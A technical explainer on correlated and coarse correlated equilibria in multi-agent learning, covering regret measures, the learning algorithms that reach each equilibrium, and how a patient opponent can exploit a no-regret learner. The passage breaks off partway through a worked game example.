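# Coarse correlated and correlated equilibria in multi-agent learning: which deviations a guarantee covers

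## What do the two equilibria promise about a player who deviates?

Correlated equilibrium and coarse correlated equilibrium are concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Each describes a pattern of joint behaviour from which no player gains by deviating alone, but they differ in which deviations they cover. Game theorists introduced both in the 1970s as extensions of Nash equilibrium. They are now standard benchmarks in multi-agent learning, where several programs, such as pricing software, bidding agents or poker bots, adjust their behaviour by playing one another many times. This is largely because simple learning rules reach both through repeated play, whereas, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in reasonable time (Hartline,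 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*).

### Games, joint distributions and recommendations

A one-shot game (also called a "normal-form" or "strategic-form" game) has a list of players, each with a finite set of actions and a payoff function. All players choose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. The list of chosen actions, one per player, is a. Player i's own action is aᵢ, everybody else's actions are a₋ᵢ, and player i's payoff is uᵢ(a). N is the number of actions a player has.

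A joint distribution π assigns a probability to every possible list a, and it can make the players' choices depend on each other. For example, two drivers might both drive on the left half the time and both on the right the other half, which they could not achieve by each tossing their own coin. A hypothetical mediator can generate such a pattern by drawing a list a from π and privately telling each player only their own entry, called their recommendation. Every player knows π, and none of them has to follow their recommendation.

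The mediator need not exist. In learning, π is usually the record of past play, meaning the share of rounds in which each list of actions occurred. A "recommendation" is then the action that a player's own algorithm chose in a round picked at random. A learner's regret is how much it would have gained by choosing differently in those rounds, and it determines which equilibrium the record approaches.

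A Nash equilibrium is the case without any tie between the players. Each randomises independently, and no player can raise their average payoff by switching to some single action. With E for the average over draws from π, the condition reads

E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every action b,

together with the requirement that π be a product of separate distributions, one per player.

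### Correlated equilibrium

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the game of Chicken to show what players can gain by dropping that requirement. Each of two players can yield or dare, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one player dares and the other yields; in the third each yields with probability 2/3 and earns 14/3 on average. A mediator could instead pick one of the three cells other than mutual daring, with probability 1/3 each, and tell each player only their own move. A player told to dare knows that the other was told to yield, so daring pays 7 and yielding pays 6. A player told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told either move, so yielding pays (6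 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both obey, and each earns 5 on average, which no mixture of the three Nash equilibria gives both players at once. People seem to behave roughly this way too. In a laboratory version of Chicken by Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed about 75% of recommendations when the mediator's draw was a correlated equilibrium and only 53% when it was not, according to the review *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024).

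The calculation has a general form. A conditional deviation is a rule φ that names a replacement for each recommendation: on hearing a, play φ(a). The rule may leave some recommendations alone and change others. A joint distribution π is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if no such rule pays:

E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every rule φ.

A player with N actions has N^N such rules, but the best rule picks the best replacement for each recommendation separately. It is therefore enough to compare obeying each recommendation that can occur with each of the N − 1 alternatives, using the player's probabilities after hearing that recommendation. This gives at most N(N − 1) inequalities per player. Each is linear in the probabilities of π, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium is much harder because the players' actions must be independent.

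Aumann had introduced the idea in a different form thirteen years earlier, in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). In that paper, players observe private random events of any kind, may disagree about their probabilities, and choose actions based on what they see. Rosenthal named the concept "correlated equilibrium" the same year. When the players agree on the probabilities, plain recommendations can replace the random events and produce the same equilibrium outcomes. For any signal, a mediator can pass on only the action the player would have chosen after seeing it. A player who could not improve on that action with the full signal cannot improve on it with less information.

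The 1987 paper also gives a reason to expect correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Aumann proved that if all players start from the same prior probabilities over everything uncertain, including one another's choices, and each always picks an action that maximises expected payoff given what they know, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that players know their own actions. Whenever a player's information leads them to choose action a, no alternative b has a higher expected payoff given that information. Averaging over all the information that leads to a gives the CE inequality for a and b.

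### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In some games correlation of this kind gains nothing. Forges and Ray mention an oligopoly in which firms with constant costs face linear demand, and the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. This led Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, to consider a wider family of correlation schemes, in which players decide whether to take part before they learn what the mediator has drawn for them. The blog post *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* (2024) describes the arrangement with envelopes. Each player receives a sealed envelope containing an action. They may leave it sealed and play anything they like, but if they open it, they must play the action inside.

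An unconditional deviation, accordingly, is a switch to one action b chosen without use of the recommendation. A joint distribution π is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no such switch pays:

E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every action b.

This is the Nash inequality word for word. Only the requirement of independence has gone.

Moulin and Vial's own example shows what players can win this way.

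| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium here is (top, left), which pays each player 3. Suppose the mediator instead draws one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. A row player who commits in advance to following the mediator earns (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 on average. Refusing and always playing top or always playing middle earns 8/3, and always playing bottom earns 1. The column player's payoffs are the same, with left and right in place of top and middle. Both players therefore commit, and each earns more than the 3 from the correlated equilibrium. But the arrangement holds only if they follow their recommendations after seeing them. A row player told to play bottom knows that the column player will play right, and would earn 4 by playing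 top instead of 2 by playing bottom.

*From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) explains the practical difference between the two concepts in terms of leaked information. The action drawn for one player can reveal something about the actions drawn for the others, and the coarse condition does not rule out gains from using that information to deviate. This may do no harm if a binding contract or a delegated program carries out the draw. But a player who can see their own next move and still change it needs the stronger condition, correlated equilibrium.

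The term "coarse" came into use long after the concept. Moulin and Vial described the concept only as an extension of Aumann's schemes, and others later called it "weak correlated equilibrium". Meanwhile, researchers on learning had reached the same set of distributions from Hannan's 1957 work on repeated decisions and named it the Hannan set. Forges and Ray trace the current name to a 2004 book by Young.

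Learning algorithms approach these conditions without ever meeting them exactly, so each has a version with a tolerance ε. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definitions. In an ε-CE, no rule φ raises any player's average payoff by more than ε. In an ε-CCE, no switch to a single fixed action does. An ε-Nash equilibrium is an ε-CCE in which the players randomise independently. The tolerance is in the same units as the payoffs, which most authors scale to lie between 0 and 1. In an ε-CE, ε limits a rule's total gain across all the recommendations it changes.

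### Why every Nash equilibrium is a CE and every CE is a CCE

An unconditional deviation to b is a constant rule φ, which replaces every recommendation with b. Of the N^N rules, N are constant. If a player cannot gain by following any rule, they cannot gain by following a constant one, so every CE is a CCE. Likewise, every ε-CE is an ε-CCE with the same ε.

If the players randomise independently, a recommendation gives a player no information about what the others will do, so the same action is best after every recommendation. No deviation rule can then do better than the best constant rule, which makes the CE and CCE conditions equivalent. Hartline therefore describes a Nash equilibrium as a CE with independent play, and equally as a CCE with independent play.

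In a game where every player has only two actions, CE and CCE coincide. A player with actions 1 and 2 who always plays 2 departs from the recommendation only when it is 1, so "always play 2" and "play 2 when told 1" are the same deviation. The same holds for "always play 1". The only other deviation swaps both actions, and its gain is the sum of the gains from the two constant rules. Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma are two-action games, so neither has a CCE that is not also a CE.

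In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Hartline's statement that all three concepts are equal holds for the payoffs and for each player's own frequencies of play, but not for the joint distribution. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) note in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* that the two players' separate frequencies in any CCE of such a game form a Nash equilibrium. The joint distribution, however, may not even be a correlated equilibrium. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors always make the same throw, each of the three a third of the time. Every round is a tie, and any fixed throw against an opponent who uses all three equally also averages zero, so this is a CCE. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told "rock" knows that the opponent will also throw rock and would gain by switching to paper.

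### A game with an action that nobody should play

The difference becomes more awkward when one action is plainly bad. An example is a symmetric two-player game with actions A, B and C. The table gives a player's payoff, with that player's action in the row and the other player's in the column.

| Own action | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
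| **C** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, C's payoff is exactly 1 less than A's. Suppose the mediator tells both players A, both B, or both C, with probability 1/3 each. Obeying gives an average payoff of (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 4/3. Always playing A gives (2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1, always playing B gives 2/3, and always playing C gives 0. Every fixed action does strictly worse than obeying, so the distribution is a CCE. It is not a CE, because the rule "play A when told C, otherwise obey" raises the payoff from 0 to 1 in a third of draws, an average gain of 1/3.

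A player with only unconditional deviations tolerates C because switching to A for good gains 1 whenever the draw is C but loses 2 whenever the draw is B, since the other player will be playing B. The switch is therefore not profitable as long as B comes up at least half as often as C, which leaves plenty of room to put more weight on C. With weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 on A, B and C, obeying and always playing A both have an expected payoff of 1. The distribution is still a CCE, even though both players now play the inferior action C half the time. In the extreme case, A has no weight, B has 1/3 and C has 2/3, and the expected payoff is 2/3 whether the player obeys, always plays A or always plays B.

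The best correlated equilibrium of the same game is a coin toss between "both A" and "both B", which gives each player a payoff of 2. In Moulin and Vial's example, the coarse condition allowed a distribution better than any correlated equilibrium. Here it also allows much worse ones, and its inequalities do not favour the good distributions over the bad.

### Why a CE never uses a strictly dominated action

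Action b strictly dominates action c when b gives the player a higher payoff than c whatever the others play. If the difference is always at least δ and the mediator recommends c with probability p, the rule "play b when told c, otherwise obey" gains at least δp on average. No such rule can gain in a correlated equilibrium, so p must be zero. In an ε-CE, p can be at most ε/δ. The argument also applies when a random mix of actions dominates c, because at least one action in the mix must gain at least as much as the mix does on average.

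In the prisoner's dilemma in Aumann's 1987 paper, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other gets 0. If a coin decided who defects and who cooperates, each player would average 3, more than under mutual cooperation. But the player told to cooperate would still defect, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the scheme fails.

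The proof needs a deviation that changes play only when c is recommended, and an unconditional deviation cannot do this. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a CCE can therefore consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Their four-action game has two good actions, A and B, which give a payoff of 1 if the players match and 0 if they do not. Each has a copy that works the same way but always gives a payoff lower by a fixed penalty. Suppose the mediator tells both players to use the copy of A half the time and the copy of B the other half. Obeying gives 1 minus the penalty, while the best fixed action matches only half the time and gives 1/2. This is a CCE for any penalty up to 1/2.

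Their second game gives both players identical payoffs, and removing dominated actions step by step leaves a single outcome, which pays each player 2. Yet the game has a CCE that spreads its weight evenly over three outcomes and pays an average of 0. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs learning algorithms without external regret that converge to a CCE made up entirely of dominated actions.

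An action is iteratively dominated if it is dominated in the original game or becomes dominated as dominated actions are repeatedly removed. An exact CE uses no such action. But Wang and colleagues, citing a 2021 theorem of Wu and others, point out that an ε-CE can consist entirely of iteratively dominated actions unless ε is exponentially small in the number of actions. This is because the bound ε/δ allows a little weight on the actions removed first, which makes the actions removed second slightly less bad, and the slack can grow by a constant factor with every round. A learner that reaches a CE with a tolerance of one per cent has therefore ruled out frequent use of actions that are clearly dominated from the start, but not necessarily of those that become dominated only later.

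### Games with states and several steps

In a one-shot game everybody chooses once. Two richer models let players choose repeatedly while the situation changes.

A Markov game has S possible states and runs for H steps. At each step, all players see the current state and simultaneously choose from at most A actions each. The state and the joint action together determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. For example, the players could be two delivery robots in a warehouse, where the state is both robots' positions, the actions are moves, and a collision delays both. One run through the H steps is an episode, and learners typically play K episodes. The history at a step consists of the states and joint actions so far.

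A policy gives the probabilities of a player's actions at each step and state or, more generally, after each history. A joint policy does the same for all players together and may correlate their actions. The value of a joint policy to a player is that player's expected total reward over the episode, and it replaces the payoff in the equilibrium definitions. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) uses the standard coarse condition, under which a joint policy is an ε-CCE if no player can raise their own value by more than ε by switching to another policy while the others keep following the joint policy.

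"One fixed alternative" covers more here than in a one-shot game, because the alternative policy may react to the state. With 10 states, 5 steps and 2 actions, a player has 2^50 (about 10^15) policies that assign an action to each state and step. For conditional deviations, *V-Learning* (2021) uses rules in which the replacement depends on the history, the current state and the recommended action. A rule that ignores the recommendation amounts to an ordinary policy, so every Nash equilibrium is still a CE and every CE is still a CCE.

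An extensive-form game is a tree in which each branching point belongs to one player or to chance, the branches are the possible moves, and the ends carry the payoffs. It drops the assumption that everybody sees the state, so players may not know exactly where in the tree they are. In poker, for example, a player cannot distinguish two positions that differ only in the opponent's cards. Positions that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must act the same way at all of them. A plan specifies one move for every information set that the player might reach.

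One can turn any such game into a one-shot game by treating each plan as a single action. All the definitions above apply unchanged, but N can be very large. A player with 20 information sets and two moves at each has more than a million plans, and Dagan and colleagues note that the number typically grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

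## Why does the kind of regret a learner controls decide which equilibrium is reached?

Players in a repeated game can reach an equilibrium by each keeping their own regret low, without knowing the equilibrium inequalities or one another's payoffs. When they all do this, the empirical distribution of their joint play approximately satisfies the inequalities, but only for the deviations that their regret measures. Low regret against fixed actions therefore leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, while low regret against rules that replace each action with another leads to a correlated equilibrium.

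### Measures of regret

Suppose a learner plays T rounds with N actions. In round t it chooses a probability pₜ(a) for each action a, then learns the payoff uₜ(a) that each action would have given in that round, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a game, uₜ(a) is the payoff of a against whatever the other players did in round t. The theory's guarantees hold however these payoffs change from round to round, even if an opponent picks them to hurt the learner. This matters in games because the other players are learning too, so their behaviour keeps changing.

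The learner's expected payoff in round t is Σₐ pₜ(a)uₜ(a). Its external regret is

max over actions b of Σₜ [uₜ(b) − Σₐ pₜ(a)uₜ(a)],

the total that the best single action would have earned minus the total the learner earned. Its swap regret is

max over rules φ of Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a)[uₜ(φ(a)) − uₜ(a)],

where φ names a replacement for each action, as in the definition of CE. Internal regret uses the second formula but allows only rules that replace one action j with one other action k and leave the rest alone. Dividing by T gives the average regret per round. A "no-regret" learner is one whose average regret falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever the payoffs.

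Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because constant rules are among the rules φ. As Blum and Mansour (2007) point out in *From External to Internal Regret*, it is also at most N times internal regret, so average swap regret vanishes exactly when average internal regret does. At a fixed tolerance, however, the two can differ greatly. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, mention a learner that picks among its N actions uniformly at random. It plays each action only 1/N of the time, so replacing a single action can gain at most 1/N on average. With a thousand actions, its average internal regret is at most 0.001, even if one action always has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0, but its swap regret is then 0.999 per round. For this reason, the definition of ε-CE used here allows rules that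 change several recommendations at once.

In the game with the inferior action C, external regret can be negative while swap regret is positive. Suppose the two players repeatedly cycle through AA, BB, CC, so that their record is the CCE with equal weights described earlier. Always playing A, the best fixed action, earns 1/3 less per round, so the average external regret is −1/3. The best swap rule, "play A instead of C", earns 1/3 more per round, so the average swap regret is +1/3. A learner that tracks only external regret would find nothing to correct, since every fixed action would have done worse. Swap regret can never be negative, because one of the rules changes nothing and gains zero.

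### From regret to equilibrium

Take the record of T rounds and turn it into a joint distribution π: pick a round t uniformly at random, then draw each player's action from the probabilities that player used in round t. Under π, player i's expected payoff E[uᵢ(a)] is the player's average payoff over the T rounds. The expected payoff of always playing b, E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)], is the average of uₜ(b) over the same rounds. If player i's average external regret is at most ε, then for every action b

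E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] − E[uᵢ(a)] = (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(b) − Σₐ pₜ(a)uₜ(a)] ≤ ε.

When this holds for every player, π is an ε-CCE. For swap regret, replacing b with φ(aᵢ) on the left and uₜ(b) with Σₐ pₜ(a)uₜ(φ(a)) on the right shows that π is an ε-CE. The converse also holds, because the argument only rewrites an average. If π is an ε-CCE, every player's average external regret is at most ε. In both cases ε is the largest average regret of any player, so a single player with high regret weakens the guarantee.

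The players in this argument randomise independently in every round, yet π can be correlated. *Introduction*, a 2026 tutorial chapter on regret in games, attributes the correlation to repetition, because π is a mixture of T distributions, one per round, and the players' actions are independent within each. For example, if two drivers both keep left for the first half of the rounds and both keep right for the second half, their record is perfectly correlated even though neither randomised.

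The guarantee covers this mixture, not the strategies the players end up with. Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose heavily when they tie. One player starts with rock and the other with scissors, and they take turns switching to the best reply. Play then cycles forever through the six pairs that aren't ties, so the strategies never settle. Over time each pair is played equally often, and that distribution is a CE. A player told "rock" knows that the other has paper or scissors with equal chance, and switching to either of those would risk a tie.

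If agents are trained together and only their final versions are released, the regret guarantee does not apply to those versions. To reproduce the equilibrium, the agents would need a shared random draw to pick a round, and each would then play its strategy from that round. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because the players' separate action frequencies in a coarse correlated equilibrium together form a Nash equilibrium, so each player can use its own average strategy without the draw.

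### Exponential weights, a learner for external regret

Learners randomise because a deterministic learner cannot guarantee low regret. An opponent who can predict its next action could give that action a payoff of 0 and all others a payoff of 1 in every round. After T rounds, the learner would have earned nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least T/2.

The standard method, exponential weights, keeps one weight per action, all starting at 1. In each round the learner plays an action with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each weight by (1 + η) raised to the power of that action's payoff, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. In an example of Hartline's, η = 1 and there are two actions. The first has a payoff of 1 in rounds one and two, and the second has a payoff of 1 in rounds three and four. Each payoff of 1 doubles a weight, so the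 weights go from (1, 1) to (2, 1), (4, 1), (4, 2) and (4, 4). In the four rounds, the learner puts probability 1/2, 2/3, 1/5 and 1/3 on the action whose payoff is 1, for an expected total of 1.7. Playing either action in every round would have given a total of 2, so the external regret is 0.3.

The total weight W gives a short proof that this works in general. A payoff u between 0 and 1 multiplies a weight by (1 + η)^u, which is at most 1 + ηu. A round in which the learner expects to earn g therefore multiplies W by at most 1 + ηg, which is at most e^(ηg). If G is the learner's total expected payoff, W ends at no more than N·e^(ηG). But W is also at least as large as the weight of the best single action, which is (1 + η)^M if that action's total payoff is M. Taking logarithms gives M·ln(1 + η) ≤ ln N + ηG, and since ln(1 + η) is at least η − η²,

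G ≥ (1 − η)M − (ln N)/η.

The first loss, ηM, comes from reacting too strongly to noise, and the second, (ln N)/η, comes from learning too slowly. Setting η = √(ln N / T) balances the two and keeps the average external regret at or below 2√(ln N / T), which goes to zero as T grows. If every player uses exponential weights, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

Play under this method need not approach the set of correlated equilibria (CEs). The weights depend only on what each action would have earned over all rounds, so they don't reflect how an action did in the rounds when the learner chose it. *Introduction* cites an earlier result that the method's swap regret can grow in proportion to T.

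### One copy of the learner per action

Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any learner with low external regret into one with low swap regret. They run N copies of the original learner, one for each action. Copy a learns the best replacement for action a in the rounds when the combined learner plays a. This is difficult because the copies themselves influence which action the combined learner plays.

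1. Every copy a proposes its own probabilities qₐ(b) for all actions b.
2. The combined learner looks for probabilities p that reproduce themselves when passed through the copies, meaning that p(b) = Σₐ p(a)qₐ(b) for every b.
3. It plays an action drawn from p and observes the payoffs u.
4. It reports to copy a the payoffs p(a)·u, scaled down by the probability of playing a.

Blum and Mansour state the method in terms of losses, so their step 4 assigns each copy its share of the loss. The probabilities in step 2 are a stationary distribution of the matrix whose rows are the copies' proposals. Such a distribution always exists and can be computed with linear algebra. If copy 1 proposes (0.9, 0.1) and copy 2 proposes (0.5, 0.5), the solution is p = (5/6, 1/6), because 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 5/6. If action 1 has payoff 0 and action 2 has payoff 1, copy 1 receives the payoffs (0, 5/6) and copy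 2 receives (0, 1/6).

Step 2 ensures that the learner gets the same distribution over actions whether it draws an action directly from p or first picks a copy a with probability p(a) and lets that copy choose. Copy a's share of the decisions therefore equals the probability that the combined learner plays a. Without this equality, copy a's regret would not correspond to the rounds in which the combined learner plays a.

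The proof adds up what the copies guarantee. Let R be an upper limit on the external regret of each copy. For any rule φ, copy a does at most R worse than it would have done by always choosing φ(a):

Σₜ pₜ(a) Σ_b qₐ,ₜ(b)uₜ(b) ≥ Σₜ pₜ(a)uₜ(φ(a)) − R.

Summed over all N copies, the left-hand sides equal Σₜ Σ_b pₜ(b)uₜ(b) by step 2, which is the payoff the combined learner earned. The right-hand sides add up to what the learner would have earned under the rule φ, minus NR. Swap regret is therefore at most NR.

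The factor N arises because a rule φ can choose the best replacement separately for each of the N actions, and each copy of the learner may fall short of its own best replacement by as much as R. External regret involves only one shortfall, because it compares the learner with a single action used in all rounds. The copies divide a single stream of payoffs, so their shortfalls are smaller than that of a learner working alone, and Blum and Mansour's sharper bound gives a factor of √N for a suitable base learner.

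### Calibrated forecasts and regret matching

Learning rules that lead to correlated equilibrium existed ten years before this reduction. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997), each player forecasts the opponent's next action with probabilities and then plays a best reply to the forecast. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the record of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

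In every round where a player chose action x, x was a best reply to that round's forecast. The expected advantage of x over another action is an average weighted by the forecast probabilities, so x is also a best reply to the average of these forecasts. Calibration makes this average match the opponent's actual frequencies in those rounds. So x was a best reply to those frequencies, which is the CE condition for the recommendation x. Forecasting errors are also a form of regret. As Peng and Rubinstein explain, a forecaster who announced 30% on days when it rained half the time regrets not having replaced "30%" with "50%".

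The result requires players to break ties between equally good replies in a fixed way. Foster and Vohra illustrate this with matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players always forecast 50–50, every reply is a tie. If both then show heads in even rounds and tails in odd rounds, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the same player loses every round. The result also depends on calibrated forecasts, and no deterministic forecasting method stays calibrated against every possible sequence. Foster and Vohra proved that a randomised method does, whatever the opponent does, so each player can achieve calibration on their own.

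*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced regret matching, which does not require players to forecast each other's actions. Each player looks at the action j it played last and computes, for every other action k, how much higher its average payoff would have been had it played k in every past round in which it played j. If the difference is positive, the player switches to k with a probability proportional to it. With the remaining probability it plays j again. If all players do this, the empirical distribution of joint play converges with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria, though it may keep moving and need not settle on a single equilibrium.

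In the game with the inferior action C, after many rounds of AA, BB, CC, a player who has just played C computes a regret of 1/3 for not having played A and starts to switch occasionally from C to A. A player who has just played A or B has no positive regret and does not switch. Hart and Mas-Colell also describe an unconditional version, which compares the average payoff with what each fixed action would have earned and controls only external regret. In this game its three regrets are −1/3, −2/3 and −4/3. Because these are all negative, the unconditional rule permits any choice, including continuing to play AA, BB, CC.

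Regret matching needs some chance of repeating the last action. Suppose two players want to match each other, start out mismatched, and always switch when another action looks better. They switch at the same time and stay mismatched forever, so their record of play is not a correlated equilibrium. Unlike the Blum–Mansour learner, regret matching is also vulnerable to an opponent who knows the procedure and can keep the player's regrets positive. Hart and Mas-Colell give a second procedure that withstands any opponent, but like Blum and Mansour's, it has to compute a stationary distribution in every round.

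### Φ-regret and the range between the two guarantees

External and swap regret differ only in the rules that they allow. Greenwald and Jafari (2003), in *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, turned the set of rules into a parameter, Φ. Each φ in Φ transforms a strategy x, such as a list of probabilities, into another strategy φ(x). If uₜ(x) is the payoff of strategy x in round t, the Φ-regret of playing x₁, …, x_T is

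max over φ in Φ of Σₜ [uₜ(φ(xₜ)) − uₜ(xₜ)].

If every player's average Φ-regret is at most ε, no player gains more than ε on average by applying a rule from Φ to its own recorded actions. This follows from the same rewriting of averages as before. When Φ contains only constant rules, Φ-regret is external regret and the record is an ε-CCE. When Φ contains all N^N rules that map actions to actions, Φ-regret is swap regret and the record is an ε-CE. Adding rules to Φ never weakens the guarantee for a given ε.

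Stoltz and Lugosi extended the definition to games whose strategies are points in a continuous region. Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, then gave a general recipe for such learners. It uses an ordinary external-regret learner whose "actions" are the rules in Φ. In each round this learner picks a rule φₜ, and the player plays a fixed point of that rule, a strategy xₜ with φₜ(xₜ) = xₜ. Afterwards the learner observes the payoff that each rule φ would have produced, uₜ(φ(xₜ)). Because φₜ does not change xₜ, the payoff credited to the chosen rule equals the payoff the player earned. The player's Φ-regret therefore equals the external regret of the rule-picking learner.

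*Learning in games* (Farina, 2024) shows that the Blum–Mansour method is a special case of this recipe. A replacement rule that may randomise is a matrix with one row of probabilities for each of the N actions. The rows can be chosen independently, so the learner over matrices splits into N learners, one per row, and its regret is the sum of theirs. The fixed point of the matrix is its stationary distribution. If only constant rules are allowed, the recipe reduces to an ordinary external-regret learner, because the fixed point of "always play x" is x itself.

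When a strategy is more complex than a choice among N separate actions, there are useful sets of equilibria between the CCEs and the correlated equilibria. Gordon and colleagues describe three, including one for games on a tree, and prove that each gives a guarantee distinct from the others and from both external and swap regret. A simple algorithm may also control more kinds of regret than it was designed for. Online gradient descent, which after each round moves the strategy a small step in the direction that would have increased its payoff, has long been used to control external regret. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that the unmodified algorithm also controls regret against a much larger family of rules, such as "shift every strategy by the same amount in the same direction, then go to the nearest permitted strategy".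 When all players use gradient descent, the record of play therefore approaches a smaller set than the CCEs. The equilibrium reached depends on every kind of regret the algorithm keeps low, including any that its original proof did not cover.

The recipe's second ingredient, a fixed point, limits how large Φ can be, because the learner has to compute it. This is easy for matrices. *Introduction* points out that for arbitrary continuous rules, finding even an approximate fixed point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, the problem correlated equilibria were meant to avoid. In 2026, Farina and Perdomo found a method that avoids fixed points, and the tutorial chapter *Phi-Regret and Multicalibration* explains it. The method achieves low Φ-regret through forecasting, as Foster and Vohra's learners did for correlated equilibrium.

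## What can go wrong when a learner controls only unconditional deviations?

Low external regret is enough to secure the best possible result in two-player zero-sum games, and in many other games it limits how much the players lose as a group. Problems arise when the players' interests overlap only partly and one of them plans ahead.

### What the coarse guarantee secures

In a two-player zero-sum game with value v, the first player can guarantee an average payoff of at least v, and the second can keep that payoff to at most v. Suppose both players keep their average external regret at or below ε, and let x̄ and ȳ be their average frequencies of play. Some fixed action of the first player earns at least v against ȳ, so the first player earned at least v − ε per round. By the same argument for the second player, the first earned at most v + ε. The average strategies are also nearly minimax,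 meaning that each nearly guarantees its player's value against any opponent. Because the second player has low regret, no fixed action of theirs would have lowered the first player's average payoff by more than ε, so x̄ guarantees at least v − 2ε. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, name this fact as a foundation of many superhuman programs for poker and Go.

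Games with more players or partly shared interests have no such value, but a bound on the players' total cost often survives. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gave a general argument for it. Let Cᵢ(s) be player i's cost in outcome s, and C(s) the sum over all players. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

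The left side adds up what each player would pay if that player alone switched from s to its part of s*. Now let s* be the cheapest outcome and draw s from any CCE. No player gains by always playing s*ᵢ, so the expected total cost E[C(s)] is at most the expected value of the left side, which is at most λC(s*) + μE[C(s)]. If μ is below 1, rearranging gives

E[C(s)] ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*).

The proof uses a single unconditional deviation per player, the switch to s*ᵢ. In a congestion game, drivers choose routes and the cost of each road rises with the number of its users. If the costs rise linearly, the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the total cost of any CCE is at most 5/2 times the optimum. Some of these games have pure Nash equilibria that reach this bound, so also ruling out profitable conditional deviations would not improve the worst case. If each player's cost is at most 10% higher than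 it would be after any fixed switch, the factor rises only from 2.5 to about 2.9.

Some games are not smooth. In network formation games, players choose which links to build and incur an infinite cost if the network becomes disconnected. One player's switch can disconnect the network, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. Roughgarden notes that in most such models the worst CCE is strictly worse than the worst pure Nash equilibrium.

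### How a patient opponent exploits low external regret

Smoothness bounds the players' total welfare but not how it is divided among them. The zero-sum argument protects a single learner only because the opponent's gains equal the learner's losses. In other games, an opponent that knows the learner's algorithm may gain by steering the learner's play.

The benchmark for such steering is the Stackelberg value, the most that one player, the leader, could earn per round by announcing a strategy first, possibly a random mix, and letting the other player choose its best reply. It is never less than the leader's payoff in a Nash equilibrium. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a leader can come arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (no better than some mix of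 the others, whatever the leader does). The leader repeats the strategy it would have announced, adjusted slightly to break ties, and the learner settles on the best reply. With several learners, the leader can earn less than its Stackelberg value, as in a two-learner game given in *Playing against no-regret players* (2022).

Whether the leader can earn more than this depends on the learner's algorithm. Exponential weights and many other standard methods are "mean-based", a term from *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). A mean-based learner almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is clearly behind another action's. Deng and colleagues use the following game to show what this allows the leader to do. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and the 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

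| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

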